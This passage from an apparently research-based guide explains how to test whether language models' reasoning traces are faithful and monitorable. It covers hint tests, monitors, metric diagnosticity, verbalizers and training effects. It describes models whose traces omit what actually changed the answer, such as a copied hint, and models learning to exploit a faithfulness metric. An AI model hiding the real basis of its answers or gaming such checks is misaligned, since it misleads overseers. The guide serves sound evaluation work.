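| No | No | No | The trace supports neither the answer nor an account of its origin |
| Not tested | Not tested | Yes | The conclusion follows from the premises, whatever the model did |

Someone still has to check the premises, such as the price on the tag.

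The results in the second row are consistent, since a note can determine which steps the model writes. Other conflicts may come from the tests themselves, so the tester should check whether the model repaired an edited step, whether a solver received a faulty translation, and whether two scorers applied different criteria.

Averaging the validity and faithfulness results would hide which test a trace failed. A valid trace that the model ignored and an invalid one that it followed might both score 50%, even though only the first is a usable argument and the second is the one that helps explain the model's mistake.

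### What no failures in 300 cases shows

Suppose the tester collects 300 independent cases in which the note changed the answer, and every trace mentions the note. The true omission rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no omissions is (1 − p)^300, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a tester finds no omissions in 300 cases, they can report with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below about 1%. For n cases without a failure, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper bound. A single omission among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

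The models in Young's *Lie to Me* followed hints at rates of 20.2% to 44.6%. At those rates, a tester would need roughly 670 to 1,490 hinted questions to collect 300 such cases. Repeating a few questions many times is not a substitute. Ten runs on each of 30 questions also produce 300 traces, but if all ten runs on a question tend to turn out the same way, the tester in effect has only 30 cases and a bound of about 9.5%.

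The calculation also assumes that the scorer recognises every omission. If it notices only 75% of them, the bound rises to about 1.3%.

By the same reasoning, the 22 cases in the university example establish little. The monitor identified all 11 changed answers, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

### Why most alarms can be false

If unfaithful traces are rare, most of the traces flagged by a detector that seems accurate can be faithful. Suppose 5% of 2,000 traces are unfaithful, and a detector flags 75% of the unfaithful traces and 10% of the faithful ones. It will flag 75 of the 100 unfaithful traces, but also 190 of the 1,900 faithful ones.

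share of alarms that are right = 75 / (75 + 190) ≈ 28%

With the same detector, this share would be 76% if 30% of the traces were unfaithful, but 7% if 1% were. If a detector is tested on a balanced set of traces, its flags may therefore be less reliable in use, where unfaithful traces may be rarer.

The detector still helps decide what to examine next. Of the 1,735 traces it clears, 25 (1.4%) are unfaithful, compared with 5% of all traces. An alarm is a reason to run a hint test or an edit test on that question, but not enough to call the trace unfaithful.

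The alarm rate is also a poor estimate of how many traces are unfaithful. Here it is 13.25%, more than twice the true rate. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

estimated rate = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.1325 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.05

This works only if the error rates come from similar traces with reliable labels, which are hard to obtain for faithfulness.

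### Faithfulness and monitorability

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To be monitorable, it only has to let a reader detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model's program works in general or only on the tests it was shown. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the reasoning, so a better reader can improve it without any change to the model.

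An unfaithful trace can be monitorable. If the model copies $66 from the note and then writes correct steps, a reader can still predict from the trace that the model will charge more than $60. A monitor that doesn't understand the subject can fail to follow even a faithful trace.

Li and colleagues found a case of monitor failure in security reviews of computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched the human reviewer's for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.56), so the material evidently contained information that the jury failed to use. The evidence that the traces were faithful is weaker, because suppressing an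 internal signal linked to the stated reasoning changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a trace can help. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and Y the property of interest. The gain, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and trace, minus that of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

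0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; C | P))

I(Y; C | P) is the information that the trace adds about the property beyond what the prompt gives the monitor. If it is zero, the trace cannot help the monitor. A trace may also give information about the answer without revealing the property, for example if it shows only whether the model will write "$66" or "66 dollars".

Real monitors fall short of this ideal because they may misjudge what the trace implies about the output or whether an output has the property. The theory covers properties of the output, so it may not apply to monitoring for faithfulness, which concerns the process that produced the output.

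Tests of faithfulness and monitorability can be similar in practice. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by simulatability. It measures monitorability with a test much like a hint test, in which a monitor must detect what changed the answer by reading only the trace. A high acknowledgement rate on a hint test may therefore be better evidence of monitorability than of faithfulness.

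*Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, that longer traces are typically more monitorable, and that monitoring traces works better than monitoring actions alone.

### Extra sampling

A system can sample several traces for one question and choose the most common answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) used 100 grade-school mathematics problems to test whether this affects faithfulness. Mehta counted a trace as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told to answer without explanation. The table shows the share of faithful traces.

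| Model | 1 trace | 5 traces | 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Each trace is a separate sample from the same prompt, so drawing more of them shouldn't change the average. This is a reason to doubt Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several traces.

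A measurement fault is more likely. With one trace per question, Claude's accuracy was 78% and 27% of its traces differed from the direct answer, so at least 51% of the direct answers must have been right. With five traces, the vote was 74.3% accurate and 89.1% of traces differed from the direct answer. If single traces were about as accurate as the vote, at most 37% of the direct answers were right, even though they came from the same prompt as before. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some data were missing.

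The other models changed much less, and only DeepSeek's rise at 20 traces was statistically significant, so the study is not good evidence that extra sampling makes traces more or less faithful. But voting limits what any one trace can explain. If three of five traces end at $66 and two at $68, the system answers $66 because of the vote, which appears in none of the traces.

### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

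Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Basu and Chakraborty cite a finding that this lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The figure comes from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who began a model's trace with flawed reasoning towards a wrong answer and let the model continue. A case counted as faithful only if it met three conditions:

- The original trace and answer were consistent.
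- The new trace and answer were consistent, or the model explained any change of position.
- The inserted reasoning changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

Two model families had versions with and without the extra training. Both versions had already learned from example solutions.

| Model | Examples only | Examples, then rewards for correct answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
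| MiMo-7B | 60.05% | 46.32% | −13.73 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 61.38% | 50.93% | −10.45 |

These are two small models. A version of MiMo that received the rewards without first learning from examples scored 58.74%, almost the same as the untrained base model's 59.33%.

The definition also counts some desirable behaviour as failure. Suppose the inserted text combines the jacket's percentages into a single net change and gets $68. A model that points out the mistake and returns to $66 fails, because the insertion changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. Han and colleagues found that models failed more often because they were inconsistent than because the insertion had no influence, but part of the fall could still come from models getting better at correcting errors.

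Other evidence suggests the opposite. Basu and Chakraborty's own scores, despite their problems, were highest for models they classified as trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that such training favours traces that help the model reach a rewarded answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve monitorability, but that the gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard. A tester therefore can't infer faithfulness from the training method and has to test the finished model.

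### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues reward a model for writing traces that make its own answer easier to predict. For each question, the model writes 16 traces with answers. The reward depends on

log p(answer | its own trace) − log(average of p(answer | trace) over all 16 traces)

If the model gives $66 a probability of 0.90 after its own trace but 0.45 on average over the 16 traces, the difference in log probability is log 2, or about 0.69. If every trace makes $66 equally probable, the difference is 0.

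Anwar and colleagues applied this training to GPT-OSS-120B and to a version that had learned to write shorter traces. They tested the models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 1 for coverage, meaning whether it contained the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Average trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 45% | 1,221 |
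| Original, then rewarded for informative traces | 0.92 | 50% | 1,337 |
| Shortened | 0.74 | 46% | 316 |
| Shortened, then rewarded for informative traces | 0.86 | 46% | 886 |

The reward recovered most of the coverage lost to shortening without reducing accuracy, but the traces became almost three times as long. In separate experiments with smaller models, adding the reward raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 out of 4 on programming tasks, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on mathematics.

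A trace can get a high coverage rating without being faithful, as the jacket trace with correct steps and a copied answer would. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers tentative evidence that rewarding informative traces improves faithfulness too. In two settings, the traces influenced the output more after training and agreed with it more often. Rewarding length alone did not improve monitorability on safety tests, so longer traces don't explain the whole improvement.

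### What limits a result to the tasks and model tested

A confidence bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. On Han and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B scored 89.9% on legal questions but 24.7% on programming. A result from 300 price questions is therefore not reliable evidence about contracts, or even about much harder price questions. Similarly, a test that uses notes from colleagues doesn't show whether the traces would mention a customer's name if it had affected the price.

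The result also applies only to the model version and settings tested. Further training can change how the model uses its reasoning traces, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. The tester should record the version, prompt, sampling settings and date, and repeat the tests after an update. If staff will see summaries of the traces, results from the raw traces may not apply to those summaries.

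Excluded cases further limit what the results cover. Han and colleagues could score only cases in which the inserted reasoning opposed the model's own view. These made up 91% of cases for questions about medical abstracts but 47% for paper reviews. A tester should report how many cases were excluded and why.

Developers' own reports may not fill these gaps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the traces help the monitors. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered all four.

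A suitable verdict for the retailer might read: "In 300 independent price questions where a colleague's wrong note changed the answer, every raw trace from this version of the model mentioned the note. With 95% confidence, the model omits the note in fewer than 1% of such cases. A separate check found invalid steps in 240 of the 300 traces, so staff should recalculate the price before using it. The tests did not cover other influences, other subjects or the summaries shown to customers."

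## Judging whether a new checking method adds anything

For testers who already have a working set of checks, a high score in the paper that introduces a new method is not enough reason to adopt it. The method may measure something other than faithfulness or validity, or it may detect only what an existing test already finds.

### Does it measure faithfulness, validity or something else?

A method's name is a poor guide to what it checks, since many authors use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency. Working out how the method would score the four traces from the jacket example is more informative.

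| What the method measures | $66 calculated | $66 copied, same text | Percentages netted, answer $68 | $24 discount, answer $66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | High | Low | High | Unknown |
| Validity | High | High | Low | Low |
| Accuracy of the answer | High | High | Low | High |
| Plausibility | High | High | High for a hurried reader | High for a hurried reader |

A method that reads only the text can't tell the first two traces apart. The $24 trace helps show whether a method measures validity or only accuracy. Its errors cancel, so a method that gives it a high score has probably checked only the answer.

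Sun also distinguishes utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal such as making better decisions. A display that helped the retailer's staff reject more wrong prices would be worth having even if it measured neither faithfulness nor validity, but its developers would need to test it on staff.

### Can it separate known cases?

Different faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four attribution methods to highlight the important words in a line from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency, which tests whether the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, ranked LIME's highlight last of the four. A metric based on how many words must be deleted before the prediction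 changes ranked it first.

To choose between metrics, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric F scores a faithful explanation u above an unfaithful one v:

D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v)

This requires pairs of explanations whose order is known, which are hard to get because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Chan and colleagues used highlights from real attribution methods as the faithful explanations and random highlights as the unfaithful ones. A random highlight could occasionally be the more faithful one, but they prove that if the chance of a wrong order is below ε for every pair, the estimate of D is off by less than ε.

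Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked best of six metrics. Metrics that depend on whether the prediction flips ranked worst, although this may partly result from how the researchers counted ties. Suppose a yes-or-no metric gives both explanations the same score in 90 of 100 pairs, scores the faithful one higher in 6, and scores the unfaithful one higher in 4. If ties count as failures, its diagnosticity is 0.06, far below the 0.5 that random scores would get. If each tie counts as half a success, its diagnosticity is 0.06 + 0.45 = 0.51, an accurate result for a metric that is nearly useless but not misleading.

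Random highlights are also an easy test. Written explanations need a different kind of unfaithful example, because random text would not look like an explanation.

### Diagnosticity with edited models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create these examples by changing what a model takes to be true. They call the result causal diagnosticity. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", the procedure is:

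1. Edit one copy of the model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital.
2. Check that both copies should answer no, but for different reasons.
3. Write a short explanation for each copy. One gives Berlin as the reason for answering no, and the other gives London.
4. Give both explanations to the metric, with the Berlin copy as the model under test. The Berlin explanation is faithful to this copy and the London explanation is not.
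5. Score the metric 1 if it prefers the Berlin explanation, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the London one, and average over many questions.

D(F) = (1/N) × Σ d, where d is the score for each of the N pairs

The answer is the same in both explanations, so a metric that only measured accuracy would score 0.5. The same idea works for counting. An unedited model should answer two when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes the model treat "countertop" as a fruit and "grape" as furniture, the answer is still two, but the reasoning has changed.

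Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four were the edit tests from Lanham and colleagues, scored by how much the probability of the answer changes. The fifth was simulatability. The sixth, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the prompt that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. It works both for reasoning written before an answer and for explanations written after it. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen and the second is for Gemma.

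| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
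| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

The filler tokens metric was the only one significantly above 0.5 in all eight measurements. Every other metric fell below 0.5 at least once. Simulatability stayed so close to 0.5 throughout that it probably scored nearly every pair as a tie, which is plausible because it records only whether a prediction was right.

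Tests generally scored much higher when they recorded the size of the change instead of only whether there was one. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler tokens test scored 0.500 in its yes-or-no version and 0.828 in its continuous version, and early answering rose from 0.496 to 0.756. Paraphrasing was the exception, and its continuous version scored lower on three of the four tasks. A paper that reports a poor result for an existing test may therefore have used a weak version of it, so readers should check which version the paper used before accepting that a new method is better.

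### How far the known cases can be trusted

The diagnosticity scores depend on how well the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava tested how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but did so less than half the time on the analogy task, perhaps because those edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities.

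If a share e of the pairs is in the wrong order, and the metric's errors have nothing to do with which pairs those are, then

measured D = (1 − e) × D + e × (1 − D)

A metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.90 would score 0.74 if 20% of the pairs were in the wrong order and 0.50 if half were. This makes the analogy results hard to interpret, including CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 on one model and 0.318 on the other.

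Most of the experiments also made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, which is the simplest method. The researchers repeated three tasks on Qwen with a method that changes the weights. These edits were more successful on analogies and object counting, but nearly 50% less successful on fact checking. The choice of editing method significantly changed the metrics' scores only on fact checking.

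Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. This avoids explanations that omit the edited fact, which edited models often produced on analogies and object counting. But the framework can therefore test only metrics that can score an explanation the model didn't write. It can't evaluate the hint test or tests that insert words into a prompt, because both need the model to write a new explanation.

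The success of filler tokens has a less flattering explanation than its scores suggest. The metric subtracts two probabilities:

score = p(answer | explanation) − p(answer | filler)

In one variant, the researchers replaced each explanation with the same three filler symbols, whatever its length. The probability after the filler is then identical for both explanations of a question, so it cancels when the metric compares them. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 after the Berlin explanation, 0.80 after the London one and 0.50 after the filler, the explanations score 0.45 and 0.30. Comparing 0.95 with 0.80 directly would rank them the same way, so the comparison depends only on the model's confidence in its answer after reading each explanation. This variant improved diagnosticity on three of the four tasks and left it unchanged on object counting.

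A model's confidence may be a useful sign that an explanation fits what the model takes to be true. But it would be misleading for the jacket trace with the copied answer, because the model could be very confident of $66 whether it calculated the figure or copied it from the note.

Known cases are more convincing if the text doesn't reveal whether the reasoning is faithful. For example, Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained small models on number chains and could establish by experiment which models used the middle step and which wrote it but bypassed it. A metric that separated these models would have detected a difference in the computation rather than in the wording. It would still need a test on larger models, whose computations are harder to establish.

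### Does it beat simple baselines?

A baseline is a simple alternative that the new method has to beat. For causal diagnosticity, Zaman and Srivastava's check of their edits already provides one. A tester could score each explanation by the probability the edited model assigns to it. By definition, the diagnosticity of this score is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation is more probable. On fact checking, that share was close to 1.0, which is higher than the diagnosticity of any of the six metrics. Word matching would probably do well too, since the prompt mentions Berlin and only one of the explanations does.

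Neither baseline is a good measure of faithfulness in general. On the traces Shen and colleagues collected, a fluency score based on the same kind of probability was only slightly better than guessing. So a new metric needs high diagnosticity on these fact-checking pairs, but achieving it doesn't prove that the metric works.

For a detector of unfaithful traces, the obvious baselines are:

- **The answer alone.** This baseline has an AUROC of 0.70 on the public version of Shen and colleagues' data, so a new detector with 0.72 would add very little.
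- **The prompt alone.** Some questions tempt models to take a shortcut, and a detector may learn to recognise the questions without learning anything about the traces.
- **The length of the trace**, which can raise any score that is summed over tokens.
- **An existing judge model**, with a carefully written prompt and the same information as the new method.

The last of these matters most for methods that read a model's activations, because developers may credit the activations for information that was already in the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this for verbalizers, which are language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A verbalizer is useful only if it conveys privileged information, meaning something an observer could not learn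 from the prompt or by asking the model.

Earlier researchers had evaluated verbalizers on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues added a simple baseline by giving the prompt and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the verbalizing model. LIT is a verbalizer trained for the task, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training. The table shows their average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

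| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline for some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays when the model was Llama, but on average the activations gave no advantage. Patchscopes did badly even though the researchers counted it as correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer.

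In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then answered the questions using the reconstructed text. For most kinds of facts, this worked about as well as LIT. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, in which case the user would learn nothing about the model under test.

The same could happen with a faithfulness detector. If a probe predicts which traces omit the colleague's note, it may be detecting the note in the activations. Its developers should compare it with a judge that sees both the note and the trace.

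### Does it add anything to an existing method?

A method can beat every simple baseline and still be redundant. Psychologists use the term "incremental validity" for how much a new test improves a prediction beyond the information already available. "Validity" here means that a test measures or predicts what it should, not that the steps of an argument follow. An aptitude test may predict job performance well, but an employer who already has applicants' school grades gains little from it if it largely repeats what the grades show.

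In this invented example, a tester has an existing judge model, two new detectors, and 1,000 traces, 200 of which are known to be unfaithful. The last two columns count only traces that the judge cleared.

| Method | Unfaithful traces flagged | Faithful traces flagged | Unfaithful traces the judge had missed | New false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing judge | 150 of 200 | 80 of 800 | – | – |
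| Detector A | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 2 | 20 |
| Detector B | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 30 | 35 |

Detector A looks much better in a paper but adds little to the judge, because it finds nearly the same traces. It finds 70% of the unfaithful traces with a false alarm rate of 10%, almost as good as the judge. The judge cleared 770 traces, of which 50 (6.5%) were unfaithful. Detector A flagged 22 of those 770, and 2 of the 22 (9%) were unfaithful, so a flag from A barely raises the probability that a cleared trace is unfaithful.

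Detector B finds only 30% of the unfaithful traces. But it flags 65 traces that the judge cleared, and 30 of those (46%) are unfaithful. Together, the judge and B find 180 of the 200 unfaithful traces, compared with 152 for the judge and A.

Adding A also raises the number of false alarms from 80 to 100, which makes it easy to overstate the gain. The tester could get a similar effect without A by making the judge flag traces more readily. If the judge alone would find 158 unfaithful traces with 100 false alarms, adding A is worse than adjusting the judge. A fair comparison therefore fixes the number of false alarms and counts how many unfaithful traces each arrangement finds. If the tester tunes how the methods are combined, the comparison should use traces that were not used for tuning.

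The comparison also depends on the labels. If they come from people who read only the text, a detector that correctly flags a copied $66 will be scored as raising a false alarm. A method meant to find what readers can't see therefore needs labels from controlled cases, in which researchers know what produced the answer.

### Does the score disappear when it should?

A negative control is a case where a method should find nothing. It is often more informative than another success, because it can show that the method scores well for the wrong reason.

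Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, trained the target model on their biographies, and had a verbalizer read the attributes from its activations. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and the LIT verbalizer identified the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names gave no clue, and to zero with entirely fictional names and attributes, which showed that it had been guessing from the names.

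They then reversed the test by teaching the fictional facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A verbalizer that only reported what was in the target's activations should have scored 0. These are the average scores over the six attributes, next to those from an experiment where both models had learned the facts.

| Verbalizer | Both models know the facts | Only the verbalizer knows them |
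|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the verbalizers did no better when the target model knew the facts than when it didn't, so their scores can't be evidence about the target's knowledge. When both models knew the facts, a simple probe trained on the target's activations also did poorly, with accuracies of 0.18 to 0.38, so the information may have been hard to extract from the activations by any method. The models had only 8 billion parameters. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues still regard verbalization as promising.

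One useful control for a faithfulness method is to take two models that both answered $66 and swap their traces. If the score doesn't fall, the method may be measuring the quality of the argument or the correctness of the answer. Mayne and colleagues used a similar control when they compared a model's own explanations with those of other models that gave the same answer. The shuffled-text objection to the unlearning test rests on the same idea.

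### Do different metrics improve together?

Two good measures of the same property should usually agree, but agreement is weak evidence that they measure that property, since both may depend on trace length or confidence. Disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong. Jia and colleagues tried an attention-blocking measure that ranked two models in the opposite order to the hint test, and they kept it only as a complementary diagnostic.

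A more demanding test is to train a model to score well on one metric and see what happens to the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) does this with a framework called FaithMATE:

1. Sample 40 traces for each question.
2. Score them with one metric, such as filler tokens, and pick out the highest and lowest.
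3. Train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Measure the trained model with every metric.

The researchers used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on elementary science and one on logic. Their metrics were the four edit tests, CC-SHAP and the unlearning test. They trained on each metric except CC-SHAP, which was too slow.

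| Trained on | Measured with | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| An edit test | A different edit test | 96 of 144 |
| An edit test | The unlearning test | 40 of 48 |
| The unlearning test | The edit tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If training shifted the other scores at random, about half of the cases would improve, so the edit tests seem to have something in common, but not enough to be interchangeable. The paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases after training on inserted mistakes. The researchers suggest this is because most edit tests reward a model for changing its answer when the trace changes, while paraphrasing rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change will improve on most edit tests but may get worse on paraphrasing.

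The averages hide some large conflicts. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to prefer traces that did well on early answering, its early answering score on the science questions rose from 0.026 to 0.081, but its score for inserted mistakes fell from 0.132 to 0.060. A developer who reported only one of these scores would conclude that the model had become more faithful or less faithful, depending on which one they chose.

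The researchers conclude that the unlearning test is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. The counts don't support this well. The researchers left out one configuration, Llama trained by imitation on the logic questions, in which four of the five other scores got worse. With it included, the unlearning test's gains carry over in 48 of 60 cases (80%), compared with 83% in the other direction.

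Improvement on several metrics at once also doesn't prove that the traces became more faithful. Accuracy on the science questions rose in every configuration, in one case from 79% to 99%, which is surprisingly high for a model of this size. If the model became more confident in the right answer, that could raise several edit scores at once, because each starts from the probability of the answer after the full trace. The researchers say only that they measured how far the metrics agree and did not verify any of them.

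Still, training a model on a new metric is a useful test of that metric. If the new score rises while every established one stays the same or falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the metric. Hase and Potts saw something like this when training greatly improved the hint score but hardly changed performance on general questions. A metric that stays accurate when models are trained on it is much more useful to developers, who may want to use it as a reward.

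### Does it work on new models and tasks at a reasonable cost?

Results from one model often don't hold for another. CC-SHAP's scores on the analogy task are one example, and LIT's accuracy is another. When the verbalizer and the target were both Llama, LIT named the right currency 79% of the time. With Ministral as the verbalizer for Llama's activations, its accuracy fell to zero for currencies and to 20% or less for the other five kinds of fact. In FaithMATE's experiments on the science questions, gains on one edit test carried over to another in 18 of 24 cases for Llama, 14 for Qwen and 13 for Gemma. Llama and Qwen are about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

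Small changes in how a tester applies a method can affect the results as much as the choice of model does. The original early answering test keeps the first third of an explanation and may stop mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava ended the shortened explanations on a complete sentence instead, the gap between the two models narrowed on three of the four tasks. A developer should try a few reasonable versions of a method on several models and report all of them.

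Running times vary greatly. These are FaithMATE's average times for one trace on an A100, a processor widely used for AI, with the time for 1,000 traces calculated from them.

| Metric | One trace | 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.042 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Early answering | 0.043 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Adding mistakes | 3.88 seconds | About 1 hour |
| Paraphrasing | 5.42 seconds | About 1.5 hours |
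| CC-SHAP | 5 minutes | About 3.5 days |
| Unlearning | 20 minutes | About 14 days |

A slow method can be worthwhile if it finds unfaithful traces that faster ones miss. In the invented example, suppose detector B takes 20 minutes per trace and the tester runs it only on the 770 traces that the judge cleared. That takes about 257 hours and finds 30 more unfaithful traces, or one for every 8.6 hours of computing. Someone also has to examine the 35 false alarms. This may be reasonable for a few high-stakes medical decisions but not for jacket prices.

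Training on a faster metric sometimes works nearly as well. On the science questions, training on filler tokens produced 83% of the gain in the unlearning score that came from training on that score itself, and on the logic questions it produced 79%. Filler tokens takes less than a ten-thousandth of the time to calculate. Early answering is just as fast, but training on it produced only 23% of the gain on the logic questions, so a developer can't assume that every fast metric will be a good substitute.

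### A checklist for a proposed method

A new method may contribute in one or more of four ways, and each calls for different evidence.

| Claimed contribution | What its developers should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A new construct, meaning a property that existing methods don't measure | A definition, and known cases that differ in this property but not in accuracy, plausibility or confidence | An existing score, or the answer alone, separates the same cases |
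| A better measurement of a known property | Higher diagnosticity on the same cases than the best version of existing tests, or more unfaithful traces found at the same false alarm rate | The gain disappears on new traces, or the method passes cases that should fail |
| Wider access, for example without a model's weights | Close agreement with a trusted method that needs the extra access, on models where both can run | The substitute ranks models in a different order |
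| Lower cost | Nearly the same verdicts on the same traces, with the time and money for both methods | The cheap version fails on harder tasks or newer models |

A new method that measures nothing new can still be useful if it costs less to run or works on models that other methods can't access. Jia and colleagues suggest that their attention-blocking measures could be useful where a model's weights are unavailable, but they would first have to agree with a trusted method on many more than two models.
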